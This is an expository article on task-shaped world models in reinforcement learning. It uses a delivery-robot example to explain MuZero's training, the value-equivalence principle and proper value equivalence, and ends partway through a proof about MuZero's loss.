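# Value-equivalent and task-shaped world models in reinforcement learning

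## Models, rewards and the question of separable knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that arrives after each action and indicates how well the task is going. Many agents contain a world model, which predicts the observations, internal states, rewards or values that follow from the agent's actions. Engineers usually train a world model to predict what the agent will observe next. They can also train it to predict only rewards, values and good actions, without requiring it to be accurate about anything else. MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, is the best-known example of this second approach.

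A task-shaped model has content that depends on the reward or policy used to train it. It may work very well for its own task, but it is harder to say how much of it would remain useful for a different one. The answer matters for the common assumption that an agent's knowledge of the world is separate from its aims.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

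The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

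A policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value function of a policy gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards from each state under that policy. The value of a state therefore depends on the rewards, the transitions and how the agent will act from then on, as well as on the state itself.

Programs compute values by repeating one small step, the Bellman update: the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a policy π and any guess v at the values as

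T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where the policy supplies the action A and the transition function supplies the next state S′. Whatever the first guess, repeating the update brings it to the true value function of π.

Take a delivery robot in a corridor, with γ at 0.9. Its policy is to drive forward. Each attempt costs 1 in battery, reaches the office with probability 0.8, and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.2 because somebody is standing in the way. In the office it receives 10 and the job ends, so the office has value 10. Start with a guess of 5 for the corridor. One Bellman update gives

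−1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 7.1

and the estimate rises from 5 to 7.1. A second update, with 7.1 in the place of 5, gives 7.48. Further updates settle at 7.56, which is the corridor's value under this policy.

Suppose the robot can also turn back to its charging dock. Turning back always succeeds and, like driving forward, gives a reward of −1. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 2 and ends the job. Turning back is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Driving forward is worth 7.56, so the robot should drive forward.

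### Learning with a model and without one

A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the agent keeps one number for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts that number towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After enough trips, the robot has two numbers for the corridor, 7.56 and 0.8, and takes the action with the larger one. It saves work by never estimating the probability of a blocked path. However, each number combines probabilities with rewards, so nobody could work out from 7.56 alone that the path is blocked one time in five.

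A model-based agent can consult a model before it acts. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics, which means the agent can predict the result of one action, then return to the same state and try another. A robot in a real corridor cannot do this, because after driving forward it must continue from wherever it ends up. The simplest learned model is a table of counts. If the robot has driven forward 50 times and reached the office 40 times, the table gives a probability of 40/50, or 0.8. For larger problems the table becomes too large, and engineers use a neural network instead.

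Planning means using a model to work out what to do. In the simplest method, forward search, the agent lists every available action, every state each action might lead to, every action from those states, and so on to a chosen depth. It adds up the rewards along the way, estimates the value of the final states, and takes the first action of the best plan. Then it observes the result and plans again. The number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. With 10 possible states and 4 actions, there are 40 combinations per step and about 100 million over five steps, so practical planners sample the tree of possibilities or search only its promising parts. Alternatively, the agent can practise in advance on sequences of states and actions imagined with the model, to train a policy that can act without searching.

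Most model-based agents store a policy or a value function as well as a model. Moerland and colleagues make this part of their definition of model-based reinforcement learning. They count AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, as model-based even though its designers gave it the rules, because it learns a policy and values that cover the whole game. If the goal changes, a stored value function still reflects the old reward, even when the model is perfect.

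Suppose the robot's job changes from delivering to recharging, so that the reward is now 10 at the dock and 2 at the office. The probabilities stay the same. A robot with a model can use the new rewards to recompute the value of turning back as 8 and of driving forward as 1.88, so it turns back without needing any new trips. The model-free robot still values driving forward at 7.56 and turning back at 0.8, and it will keep driving to the office until enough poor results have overwritten those values.

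The term "world model" can mislead, because a model in the ordinary technical sense can include the agent's goal. Moerland and colleagues remark that the reward function is technically part of the model, but set it aside because a single extra number is usually easy to learn. Grimm and colleagues define a model as the reward function and transition function together. The robot can change jobs quickly because its transitions are stored in a separate table, so only the rewards need replacing.

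### Where the states come from

In the example so far, the robot receives the label "corridor". A real robot gets a camera image, and one image of a door may match many places in a building. The agent therefore has to summarise what it has seen and done in an internal vector, the latent state, and use its model to predict forward from that state.

In a typical design, an encoder network compresses each new image into a short vector, and an update step combines this vector with the previous latent state and the last action to produce the current latent state. A dynamics network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Planning can run on latent states alone. A decoder, which turns latent states back into predicted images, is optional. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) avoids assuming a one-to-one match between the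 latent state and the true state of the environment.

The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, determines what the latent state contains. If the loss compares predicted images with real ones, the latent state has to include the colour of the corridor walls. If the loss covers only predictions of rewards, values and actions, the latent state can omit the colour unless it helps predict one of those. A goal can therefore enter a model through the choice of what to represent, before the model has predicted any transitions.

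### Learning the world first, or learning it for a purpose

The usual practice is to learn the dynamics first and use them later, which Grimm and colleagues describe as a conceptual separation between learning a model and using it. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the transitions the agent observed as probable as possible. This loss includes neither a policy nor a value function, so it gives equally large and equally frequent errors the same weight, even when one concerns a crucial transition and the other a transition that never matters.

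Oh (2026) makes the case for this practice in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. Model-free reinforcement learning ties the agent to one task, so a new task requires a new reward and a policy learned from scratch. World models are supposed to solve this by "decoupling the representation of environment dynamics from task-specific objectives", so that the agent can reuse one model for many goals.

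DreamerV4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, comes close to the ideal. As *Reinforcement Learning* recounts, its developers trained the world model on 2,500 hours of recorded play, labelled with the players' keyboard and mouse actions but with no rewards. Afterwards they trained a policy to copy human play and improved it inside the model, using reward functions specific to Minecraft. No reward entered the training of the world model at all. (The people in the recordings had goals of their own, of course, and whatever Minecraft players seldom do will be thin in the data.)

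Oh's account has a difficulty, though, because he also describes latent states as keeping "task-relevant structure while discarding irrelevant details". If the first task determines which details are discarded, a later task may need one of them. A model can be safely reused across tasks only if it keeps what all of them will need, and designers seldom know everything that includes.

No realistic model can represent everything, so Grimm and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity is better used if its builders consider what the model will be used for. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small network that learns to predict images. The network may use its capacity on the background, because the background covers most of the picture and predicting it well lowers the average error most. The small moving objects that matter for control are then predicted less accurately.

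In practice, designers mix the two approaches. The overview classifies world models by their training losses. It puts Dreamer, the family that includes DreamerV4, under models that predict observations, and MuZero under models that predict rewards, values and policies. Several other systems predict values together with latent states or observations. Zhu, who writes about agents for many tasks, also allows that a model may be optimised for decisions and not for predictive accuracy alone.

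The robot example shows how a purpose-built model can work for one task and fail for another. Suppose the model is exactly right about driving forward but gives turning back a 0.1 chance of reaching the dock, when the true chance is 1, and otherwise leaves the robot stuck in the corridor. This error is harmless for deliveries, because driving forward is still the best action and its value is still 7.56. A loss based only on the value of the best policy and the choice of action would therefore not penalize the error. But if the job changes to recharging, planning with the faulty model still selects driving forward, even with the correct rewards for the new job. The expected value of that choice is 0.54, while turning back would yield 8.

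### Three senses of separability

Knowledge and goals are easy to separate in mathematical notation. Zhu indexes the transition function by environment and the reward function by task, so the task does not appear in the transitions. He also leaves the task out of the data for learning dynamics, assuming that once the action is fixed, what happens next does not depend directly on the agent's goal. This is formal separability, meaning that the environment's dynamics and the reward can be written as two independent objects.

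Every Markov decision process specifies its dynamics separately from its rewards, whatever agent acts in it. This formal separability therefore does not show how a particular agent stores what it has learned, or whether the agent could keep all its knowledge while taking on another goal. The best-known claim that this question affects is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal.

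An agent has internal separability if it stores its knowledge of the world and its goal in distinct parts. It has practical separability if one can give it a new goal without making it relearn the world. The model-free robot has neither, even though its environment is formally separable, because it stores only two numbers and both are useless for the new job.

A system can have internal separability without practical separability, or the reverse. A goal-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the goal as an input alongside the state. It may switch immediately between goals of the kind it has practised, even if nobody could identify separate parts that hold the knowledge and the aim. The robot with the faulty model stores its transition table and its rewards separately, so anyone can swap the rewards, but the swap fails because the table is wrong exactly where the new job depends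 on it. The robot lacks goal-general knowledge, which is knowledge that supports good action under goals outside its training.

A robot can end up in that position even if nobody deliberately shaped its model to a task. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents often alternate between improving the model and planning with it, and that the half-trained policy determines which data they collect next. A robot that learns early that the office gives a high reward will seldom visit the dock. Maximum likelihood then fits the model to the transitions the robot has seen, most of which it collected while pursuing the old goal.

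## How MuZero learns a model from rewards, values and search

MuZero trains its world model on the rewards it received, estimates of how much reward would follow, and the actions its own search favoured. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the program in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) and published the final version under the same title in *Nature* (2020). The search and most of the training procedure come from AlphaZero.

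### AlphaZero, with the rules supplied

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero a simulator of each game and a randomly initialized neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a vector p of move probabilities and a number v, the expected result. Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead, using the simulator to compute the position after each move it considers and the network to evaluate that position. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they account for what the moves lead to.

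AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the error in the predicted result, −πᵀ log p shrinks as p approaches π, and c‖θ‖² keeps the network's parameters θ small. The improved network guides the next search, which supplies better training targets for the next round. The finished program did not lose any of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

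AlphaZero's search needs the rules to find the position after a move, the legal moves in that position, and whether the game has ended. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead, and receives a list of legal moves only for the real current position. The network learns to avoid illegal moves in imagined positions because none ever occurs in its training games. The search also has no signal that an imagined game has ended, so it can continue past checkmate. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after that point.

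### The three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f returns action probabilities and a value for any latent state. The superscript k counts imagined steps, and the subscript t counts real ones.

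In Atari games, h compresses the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. In Go, it receives the last eight board positions. After this encoding, MuZero plans using only g and f, and never generates an image of an imagined future.

The dynamics function is deterministic, so each action leads to one latent state even when the outcome depends on chance. For the delivery robot, that state would have to represent both reaching the office and being stuck behind somebody in the corridor. If f gave it a value of 9.51, the probability-weighted average of 10 and 7.56, the corridor's value would still be correct at −1 + 0.9 × 9.51 = 7.56. A model can therefore predict the right value using a latent state that matches no situation the robot could be in.

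### Searching among latent states

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. The root is s⁰, each branch is an action, and every other node is a latent state produced by g. For each action a at each node s, the search stores the number of visits N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) found on those visits, and the policy prior P(s, a), which is the probability that f assigned to the action.

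Each round of the search, or simulation, starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. C equals 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits. Scores in Atari games have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far.

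Suppose the search has tried "left" 12 times and "right" 4 times, with average values of 0.7 and 0.6. If the priors are 0.6 and 0.4, "left" scores 0.93 and "right" scores 1.00, so the search tries "right" next despite its lower value. If the priors were 0.95 and 0.05, the scores would be 1.07 and 0.65, and the search would try "left" again. The policy prior therefore affects which parts of the model the search uses. In its training games, MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so the search sometimes tries actions to which f gives a low prior.

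A simulation continues until it takes an action that leads to no existing node. Then g computes the reward and the new latent state, and f evaluates that state. For a path of l steps, the program calculates

r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

which is the Bellman update applied step by step along the path. It averages this result into Q for the root action and adds one to its visit count. Actions further down receive the same treatment, each with the return from its own point onwards.

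MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chooses its action from the visit counts at the root:

probability of a = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

Suppose 50 simulations gave three actions 30, 15 and 5 visits. With the temperature T at 1, their probabilities of being played are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With T at 0.25, the most visited action has a probability of 0.94. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, during training, so play was more varied early on and the most visited action was chosen more often later. The plain visit proportions, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, also become the policy target, π.

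### One segment through the loss

MuZero stores its games in a replay buffer, with the observations, actions, rewards and search results from every step. For each training example it draws a moment t from the buffer and replays the next K real actions through the model. K was 5 in all the published experiments. The loss is

l_t(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

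where lᵖ, lᵛ and lʳ measure the errors in the policy, value and reward, z is the value target, and u is the reward the agent actually received. The reward sum starts at k = 1 because no imagined action comes before s⁰.

For example, a segment from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man might show the agent eating a pellet worth 10 points on the third of the five actions. The representation function encodes the images up to t as s⁰. Then f produces p⁰ and v⁰ from s⁰, and the loss compares them with π_t and z_t. Next, g takes s⁰ and the real action a_{t+1} and returns r¹ and s¹. The loss compares r¹ with a reward of 0, and f's outputs for s¹ with π_{t+1} and z_{t+1}. The next step works the same way.

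At k = 3 the reward target is 10. To predict it, the model must carry forward, through s¹ and s², whatever in the original images showed a pellet on this route. After two more steps there are 17 errors in total: six for the policy, six for the value and five for the reward. Training traces these errors back through each use of g to h and adjusts all three functions together.

This calculation does not use the images from t + 1 to t + 5 as inputs or targets. They affect it only because MuZero had already used them to choose its actions and run the searches that produced the later policy targets.

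In a board game, the terms at k = 0 amount to AlphaZero's loss. Only the terms for later steps train the dynamics function.

### Value targets and reanalyse

An Atari game can last half an hour, so MuZero does not wait for the end to calculate a value target. It adds up the next n rewards and then uses the search's own estimate, ν, of everything after that:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

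Schrittwieser and colleagues set n to 10 and γ to 0.997. If the pellet is the only reward in those ten steps and the search then estimates a further 200 points, the target is 9.94 + 194.08 = 204.02. Most of this target is MuZero's own estimate. Real rewards gradually correct such estimates, with the corrections spreading back from later states to earlier ones.

In chess, shogi and Go, the value target is the undiscounted final result of the game. These games give no rewards before the end, so DeepMind left out the reward term. The dynamics function for chess therefore learned entirely from game results and the search's move probabilities.

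Policy and value targets go out of date as the networks improve. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze returns to stored games and repeats the search with its latest parameters, leaving the recorded rewards unchanged. The new search results supply the policy target in 80 per cent of updates. A recent copy of the network supplies the estimate at the end of the value target, and n falls to 5. This lets MuZero learn more from each game. The variant drew 2.0 training samples per state, compared with 0.1 in the standard version.

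### Where the goal enters

Every target in the loss depends on the reward. The reward target is the reward itself, and the value target is a sum of rewards plus an estimate of later ones. The policy target depends on the reward less directly, through the search's visit counts, which depend on predicted rewards and values. In board games, the final result serves as the reward.

If the delivery robot's job changed to recharging, the observations and actions recorded on its trips would stay the same. A model trained on that recording by maximum likelihood could therefore keep all of its old training targets, but MuZero would need new ones for its rewards, values and policy.

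The loss doesn't require s¹ to contain enough information to reproduce the next image, or to match the latent state that h would compute from that image. (EfficientZero, a later system, added a loss for this match.) The 2020 paper describes the agent as free to "invent, internally, any dynamics that lead to accurate planning". According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), Grimm and colleagues later proved that driving a simplified version of MuZero's loss to zero makes the model's value functions correct for a given set of policies.

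A model that is allowed to leave out information may still keep it. The winner of a Go game can depend on almost any stone on the board, so a latent state that predicts the winner well may have to represent most of the position.

MuZero also has no separate table of rewards that an engineer could replace. The same function predicts both the next latent state and the reward, and the policy prior and value function both reflect the old goal. Changing the goal would require new reward, policy and value predictions, which would still depend on latent states learned from the old targets. Oh describes a very different arrangement, in which an agent keeps its dynamics and receives a new objective. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and left sharing a model between environments to future work, so their results do not show how much would carry over.

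### Earlier models without observations

Before MuZero, *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) also planned with a model that did not predict observations. It built value iteration, a planning method, into a neural network. Value iteration repeats the Bellman update, using the best action at each state instead of the action a fixed policy would take. On a grid map, one repetition has the same form as a standard image-processing layer followed by a maximum over actions, so a network can perform many repetitions and training can adjust the whole calculation. The network learns its own map of rewards and its own transitions. Tamar and colleagues noted that these need not be the true ones, as long as the resulting plan avoids obstacles and reaches the goal.

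In *The Predictron*, Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) trained an abstract model, without a map, only to predict values accurately. One step in the model could stand for several steps in the world, such as a jump to the end of a corridor. The Predictron could not choose actions, because it only predicted what would happen under fixed behaviour. To avoid fitting the model to a single task, Silver and colleagues trained it on many artificial rewards at once. In a simulated game of pool, it learned 280 value functions, covering 14 kinds of event for each of four balls at five discount factors. Training a model to predict values for more kinds of reward can therefore make it much broader than MuZero's.

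In *Value Prediction Network* (2017), Junhyuk Oh, Singh and Lee added actions to the model and argued that planning requires predicting future rewards and values, not future observations. Their agent learned values by Q-learning and used them in a simple lookahead search. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this work perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero, which added a learned policy to guide the search. In *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017), Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues put a small search tree inside the network that estimates action values, and trained the tree and the estimates together. They reported better results than Value Prediction Network on a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games.

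### The results of 2019 and 2020

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although it had to learn its model while AlphaZero was given a simulator. It also set a record at the time on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 per cent, its median score was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used about half as many frames of play. Trained on far fewer frames, 200 million per game, the Reanalyze version had a median of 731 per cent, compared with 431 per cent for the best model-free competitor.

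Despite these medians, MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753 points. In such a game, the agent can't learn much from its reward and value targets until it finds a reward. Before then, even a latent state with no information about the screen could correctly predict a score of zero. A model trained to predict images would still have learned something about the rooms and ladders, though that alone would not have been enough for the agent to work out where to go.

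The experiments suggest that searching with the learned model helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero continued to improve with up to 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it matched AlphaZero's search with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains from extra search were much smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations, and choosing actions from the policy alone already worked well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate, and that by the end of training the policy had learned from search to choose good actions without it.

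Search still mattered during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with the same size network, but trained with a Q-learning loss and no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. MuZero learned a good policy in that game with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions. High Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that the model could evaluate a long, unfamiliar plan, because search may have helped mainly by supplying better training targets.

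Researchers have since changed MuZero's search and applied the method to more kinds of problems. A revised search by Danihelka and colleagues plays strong Go with as few as two or four simulations per move, according to He and colleagues. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version for environments where chance affects the outcome, which the original deterministic model did not address, and another that controls the bit rate in video compression. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, covers MuZero alongside the other main approaches to learning with a model.

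## Value equivalence: which facts a model may leave out

MuZero's training allows its model to be wrong about anything that doesn't affect its predictions of rewards, values and actions. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues formalized this idea as the principle of value equivalence, which treats two models as the same if they give the same Bellman updates for the policies and value functions the agent will use. This definition let them work out how much freedom a task leaves the model, and how quickly that freedom disappears as the agent has more to predict.

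### A wrong prediction with the right value

As before, a model includes the rewards as well as the transitions. Choose a set of policies, Π, and a set of functions, V, each of which assigns a number to every state. These functions may be the true value functions of some policies, or rough guesses that come up during planning. Two models are value equivalent for Π and V if

T_π[v] = T̃_π[v] for every π in Π and every v in V

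where T_π is the Bellman update in one model and T̃_π is the update in the other. Usually one of the two is the environment itself. An agent that only ever computes these updates would plan identically with either.

Suppose that an action gives no immediate reward, that γ is 0.9, and that the action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 3. A learned model predicts instead that the action always leads to a third state, C, which has a value of 2. The two updates are

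environment: 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.8

model: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The model assigns zero probability to both places where the agent can end up, and probability one to a place the agent can never reach. Its error for these values is still zero, so more training on them would not correct its predictions.

If the goal changes so that A, B and C are worth 0, 4 and 10, the correct update is still 1.8, but the model gives 9. If another action is worth 5 under the new goal, the agent will choose the one worth 1.8 instead.

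### How more policies and functions narrow the choice

Each function in V tests one average over the possible next states. Let the model in the example give A, B and C the probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. To match the environment on the old values, it must satisfy

p_A + 3p_B + 2p_C = 2

Because the probabilities sum to 1, this holds whenever p_A equals p_B. The model could give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, or 0.3 each with 0.4 for C, or it could give C a probability of 1. The new values add the condition 4p_B + 10p_C = 2. Only the true probabilities, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, satisfy both conditions, so a model trained on the two goals together would have to learn them.

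Grimm and colleagues show that this holds generally. Adding a policy or a function can remove models from the acceptable set but can never add one. The true model always stays in the set, and with all policies and all functions it is the only one left. (If the agent's network is too small to represent the true model, none is left.)

To cover every policy, it is enough to include, for each action, the policy that takes that action in every state. Any other policy is a mixture of these in each state, and its Bellman update is the same mixture of their updates. Similarly, if the model's rewards are right and its updates are correct for two functions, its updates are also correct for any weighted sum of the two. A new function therefore narrows the choice of models only if it is not a weighted sum of the functions already included.

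For a finite number of states, Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom remains, assuming that the rewards are known. With |S| states and |A| actions, each pair of a state and an action needs |S| − 1 probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. A completely free transition model therefore has (|S| − 1)|S||A| dimensions. Now take m policies, none of which is a state-by-state mixture of the others, and k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The dimension of the set of value-equivalent models is at most

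|S|(|S||A| − mk)

Policies and functions multiply in this formula, so each new function counts for more when there are more policies to apply it to. With 4 states, 2 actions and m = 2, the bound is 4 × (8 − 2k):

| Functions (k) | Bound on the remaining dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 |

The bound starts from all 32 entries in the transition tables and subtracts 8 for each function, leaving 24 after the first. A free model already has only 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 dimensions, so the first function appears to remove none. This is because the bound ignores the fact that each row of probabilities sums to 1. A first function can in fact remove no dimensions if it gives every state the same number, because every model averages a constant correctly. If the functions vary between states in sufficiently different ways, three are enough to determine this model completely, just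 as two were enough for A, B and C.

With only one policy, the bound is still 16 after four functions. The updates for a policy that always turns left contain no information about turning right, however many functions the agent tries.

### Choosing which errors to make

A small model has to be wrong about something, and maximum likelihood may choose the wrong thing. Grimm and colleagues demonstrate this with three states, where the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead to state 1. From state 1, the agent can take action a or action b, and a is better because it is more likely to keep the agent where it is. The model, however, can represent only distributions that give states 1 and 3 the same probability. Training it in the two ways gives these probabilities of reaching states 1, 2 and 3 from state 1:

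| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the chance of state 2 exactly right but halves the chance of state 1, so planning with that model selects b. For the second model, Grimm and colleagues used a single function, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. This model describes action a very badly, since it rules out an outcome that happens 40 per cent of the time. But it gets as close as it can to the probability of state 1, the only one that matters here, and planning with it selects a.

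Grimm and colleagues then compared the two methods in three small environments. Four rooms is a grid of 68 squares with a reward in one corner. In catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent collected data by acting at random, learned a model, used the model to plan a policy, and tried that policy in the real environment. In four rooms and catch, they limited the models' rank, meaning that each state had to lead to one of a limited number of intermediate categories, and each category to the next states. In cart-pole, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network.

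Grimm and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times, and the value-equivalent models generally produced better policies than models trained to predict the next state. When trained with the value functions of random policies, the value-equivalent models did better in every reported setting of four rooms and catch, with the largest advantage when the model was smallest. They also did better in cart-pole, where the functions were randomly generated neural networks. These are toy problems, and the agent planned for the same reward throughout, so the experiments show the benefit of a task-shaped model but do not test its drawbacks.

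### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves designers to choose the functions, and if they choose too many, the model has to represent everything again. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduces a weaker condition that avoids both problems. It starts by comparing models after several Bellman updates instead of one. A model is order-k value equivalent if k updates in the model give the same result as k updates in the environment, even if every intermediate result is wrong.

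They use a ring of states to show how wrong a value-equivalent model can be. In the smallest version, a guard must walk back and forth between two rooms. He receives a reward of 1 for leaving the left room and 0 for leaving the right. With γ at 0.9, the left room has a value of 5.26 and the right room 4.74. In the model, the guard never moves, and he receives 0.526 at every step in the left room or 0.474 at every step in the right. Over two steps, his discounted rewards total 1 from the left room and 0.9 from the right, as they do in reality, and in both the model and reality he ends in the room where he started. The model is therefore order-2 value equivalent for every function and gives both rooms the right long-run value, although it is wrong about every movement and every reward.

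As k grows, the starting function matters less and less, because repeated updates lead to the policy's value function from any first guess. In the limit the functions drop out of the definition. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

This requirement is much weaker than ordinary value equivalence for all functions, because each policy's update has to be correct only for that policy's own value function. Many wrong models can therefore meet it even when Π contains every possible policy. Suppose that A, B and C in the earlier example are places where the job ends, with payoffs of 1, 3 and 2 that no policy can change. The model that always predicts C then gives the right value for every policy, and so does every model that gives A and B equal probabilities.

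Irrelevant detail has the same effect. Suppose the robot's corridor has lights that change colour, and the colour affects neither the rewards nor the actions of the policies in Π. Then for each colour, there is an acceptable model that predicts the lights will always be that colour. Ordinary value equivalence for all functions would rule these models out, because one of those functions is 1 when the lights are red and 0 otherwise.

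Grimm and colleagues tested how much value-equivalent models can differ, using a larger version of four rooms with 104 squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and 20 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. They trained 120 randomly initialized models for each of several orders of value equivalence, using a pool of 100,000 random policies and functions. The trained models differed more from one another at higher orders, and most of all under proper value equivalence, although some of this variation may reflect incomplete training. When they ran the environment's best policy inside one of the proper models, the agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid. A model with such moves can still give the right values if the effects of the moves cancel out.

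### Why the guarantee depends on the reward

If a model is properly value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, so an agent can safely plan with the model. Suppose a policy were optimal in the model but not in the environment. Some other policy would then have a higher value in the environment from at least one state. Each policy has the same values in the model as in the environment, so the other policy would also have a higher value in the model from that state, which contradicts the first policy being optimal in the model.

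The argument needs only deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Grimm and colleagues therefore recommend training on deterministic policies alone. This leaves at least as many acceptable models as training on all policies, and sometimes more. In the four rooms environment, it gave better plans when they limited the rank of the model. They also explain that no deterministic policy can safely be left out, because the omitted policy may be the only optimal one, and the model could give it too low a value.

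Every step of this proof concerns values under one reward. Under a new reward, the same policies have new value functions, which the model need not match. The model that always predicts C is optimal under every policy when the payoffs are 1, 3 and 2, but fails when they are 0, 4 and 10.

Some changes of goal are harmless. If the new payoffs are 0, 4 and 2, the model that always predicts C is still correct, because C is still worth the average of A and B. The same is true if all the payoffs double, or if each rises by 5. The model carries over to goals that preserve this relation, but an agent cannot tell from its old rewards whether a new goal does.

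The guard's model is worse, because its false rewards and false movements compensate for each other. Suppose its rewards are replaced with a correct table for a new job, in which the guard receives 1 for leaving the right room. The right room should now be worth 5.26 and the left 4.74, but the model, in which the guard never moves, values them at 10 and 0. The model therefore has internal separability without practical separability, because its transitions give correct values only with the old rewards.

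### What MuZero's loss guarantees

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero might perform well because its training involves a wide range of policies and functions. A year later, they proved a narrower result. A slightly simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper bound on the proper value-equivalence error, but only for the policy the agent is currently using to play.

They drop the policy term from the loss, use squared errors, and assume that the search's value estimates equal the network's own, v. For a policy π, the quantity they want to bound is

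‖v_π − T̃ᴷ_π[v_π]‖

which is the error after applying K updates in the model to the policy's true value function. If this is zero, the model is properly value equivalent for π. The size of an error is an average over the states that the policy visits, so mistakes in places it rarely goes count for little.

The proof has three steps:

1. MuZero's loss averages squared errors over individual games. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the loss is at least as large as the squared gap between the expected targets and the expected predictions.

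2. The value error before any imagined step measures how much v changes when the agent applies n real updates to it. Those n updates reduce the distance to v_π by a factor of γⁿ. If v hardly changes, it must already be close to v_π, and the distance is at most the change divided by 1 − γⁿ. The value error after K imagined steps, together with the reward errors, measures how far K updates in the model depart from the real ones.

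3. The error in the formula above cannot exceed the sum of two parts: one from the distance between v and v_π, and one from the difference between the model's updates and the real ones. The loss limits both parts.

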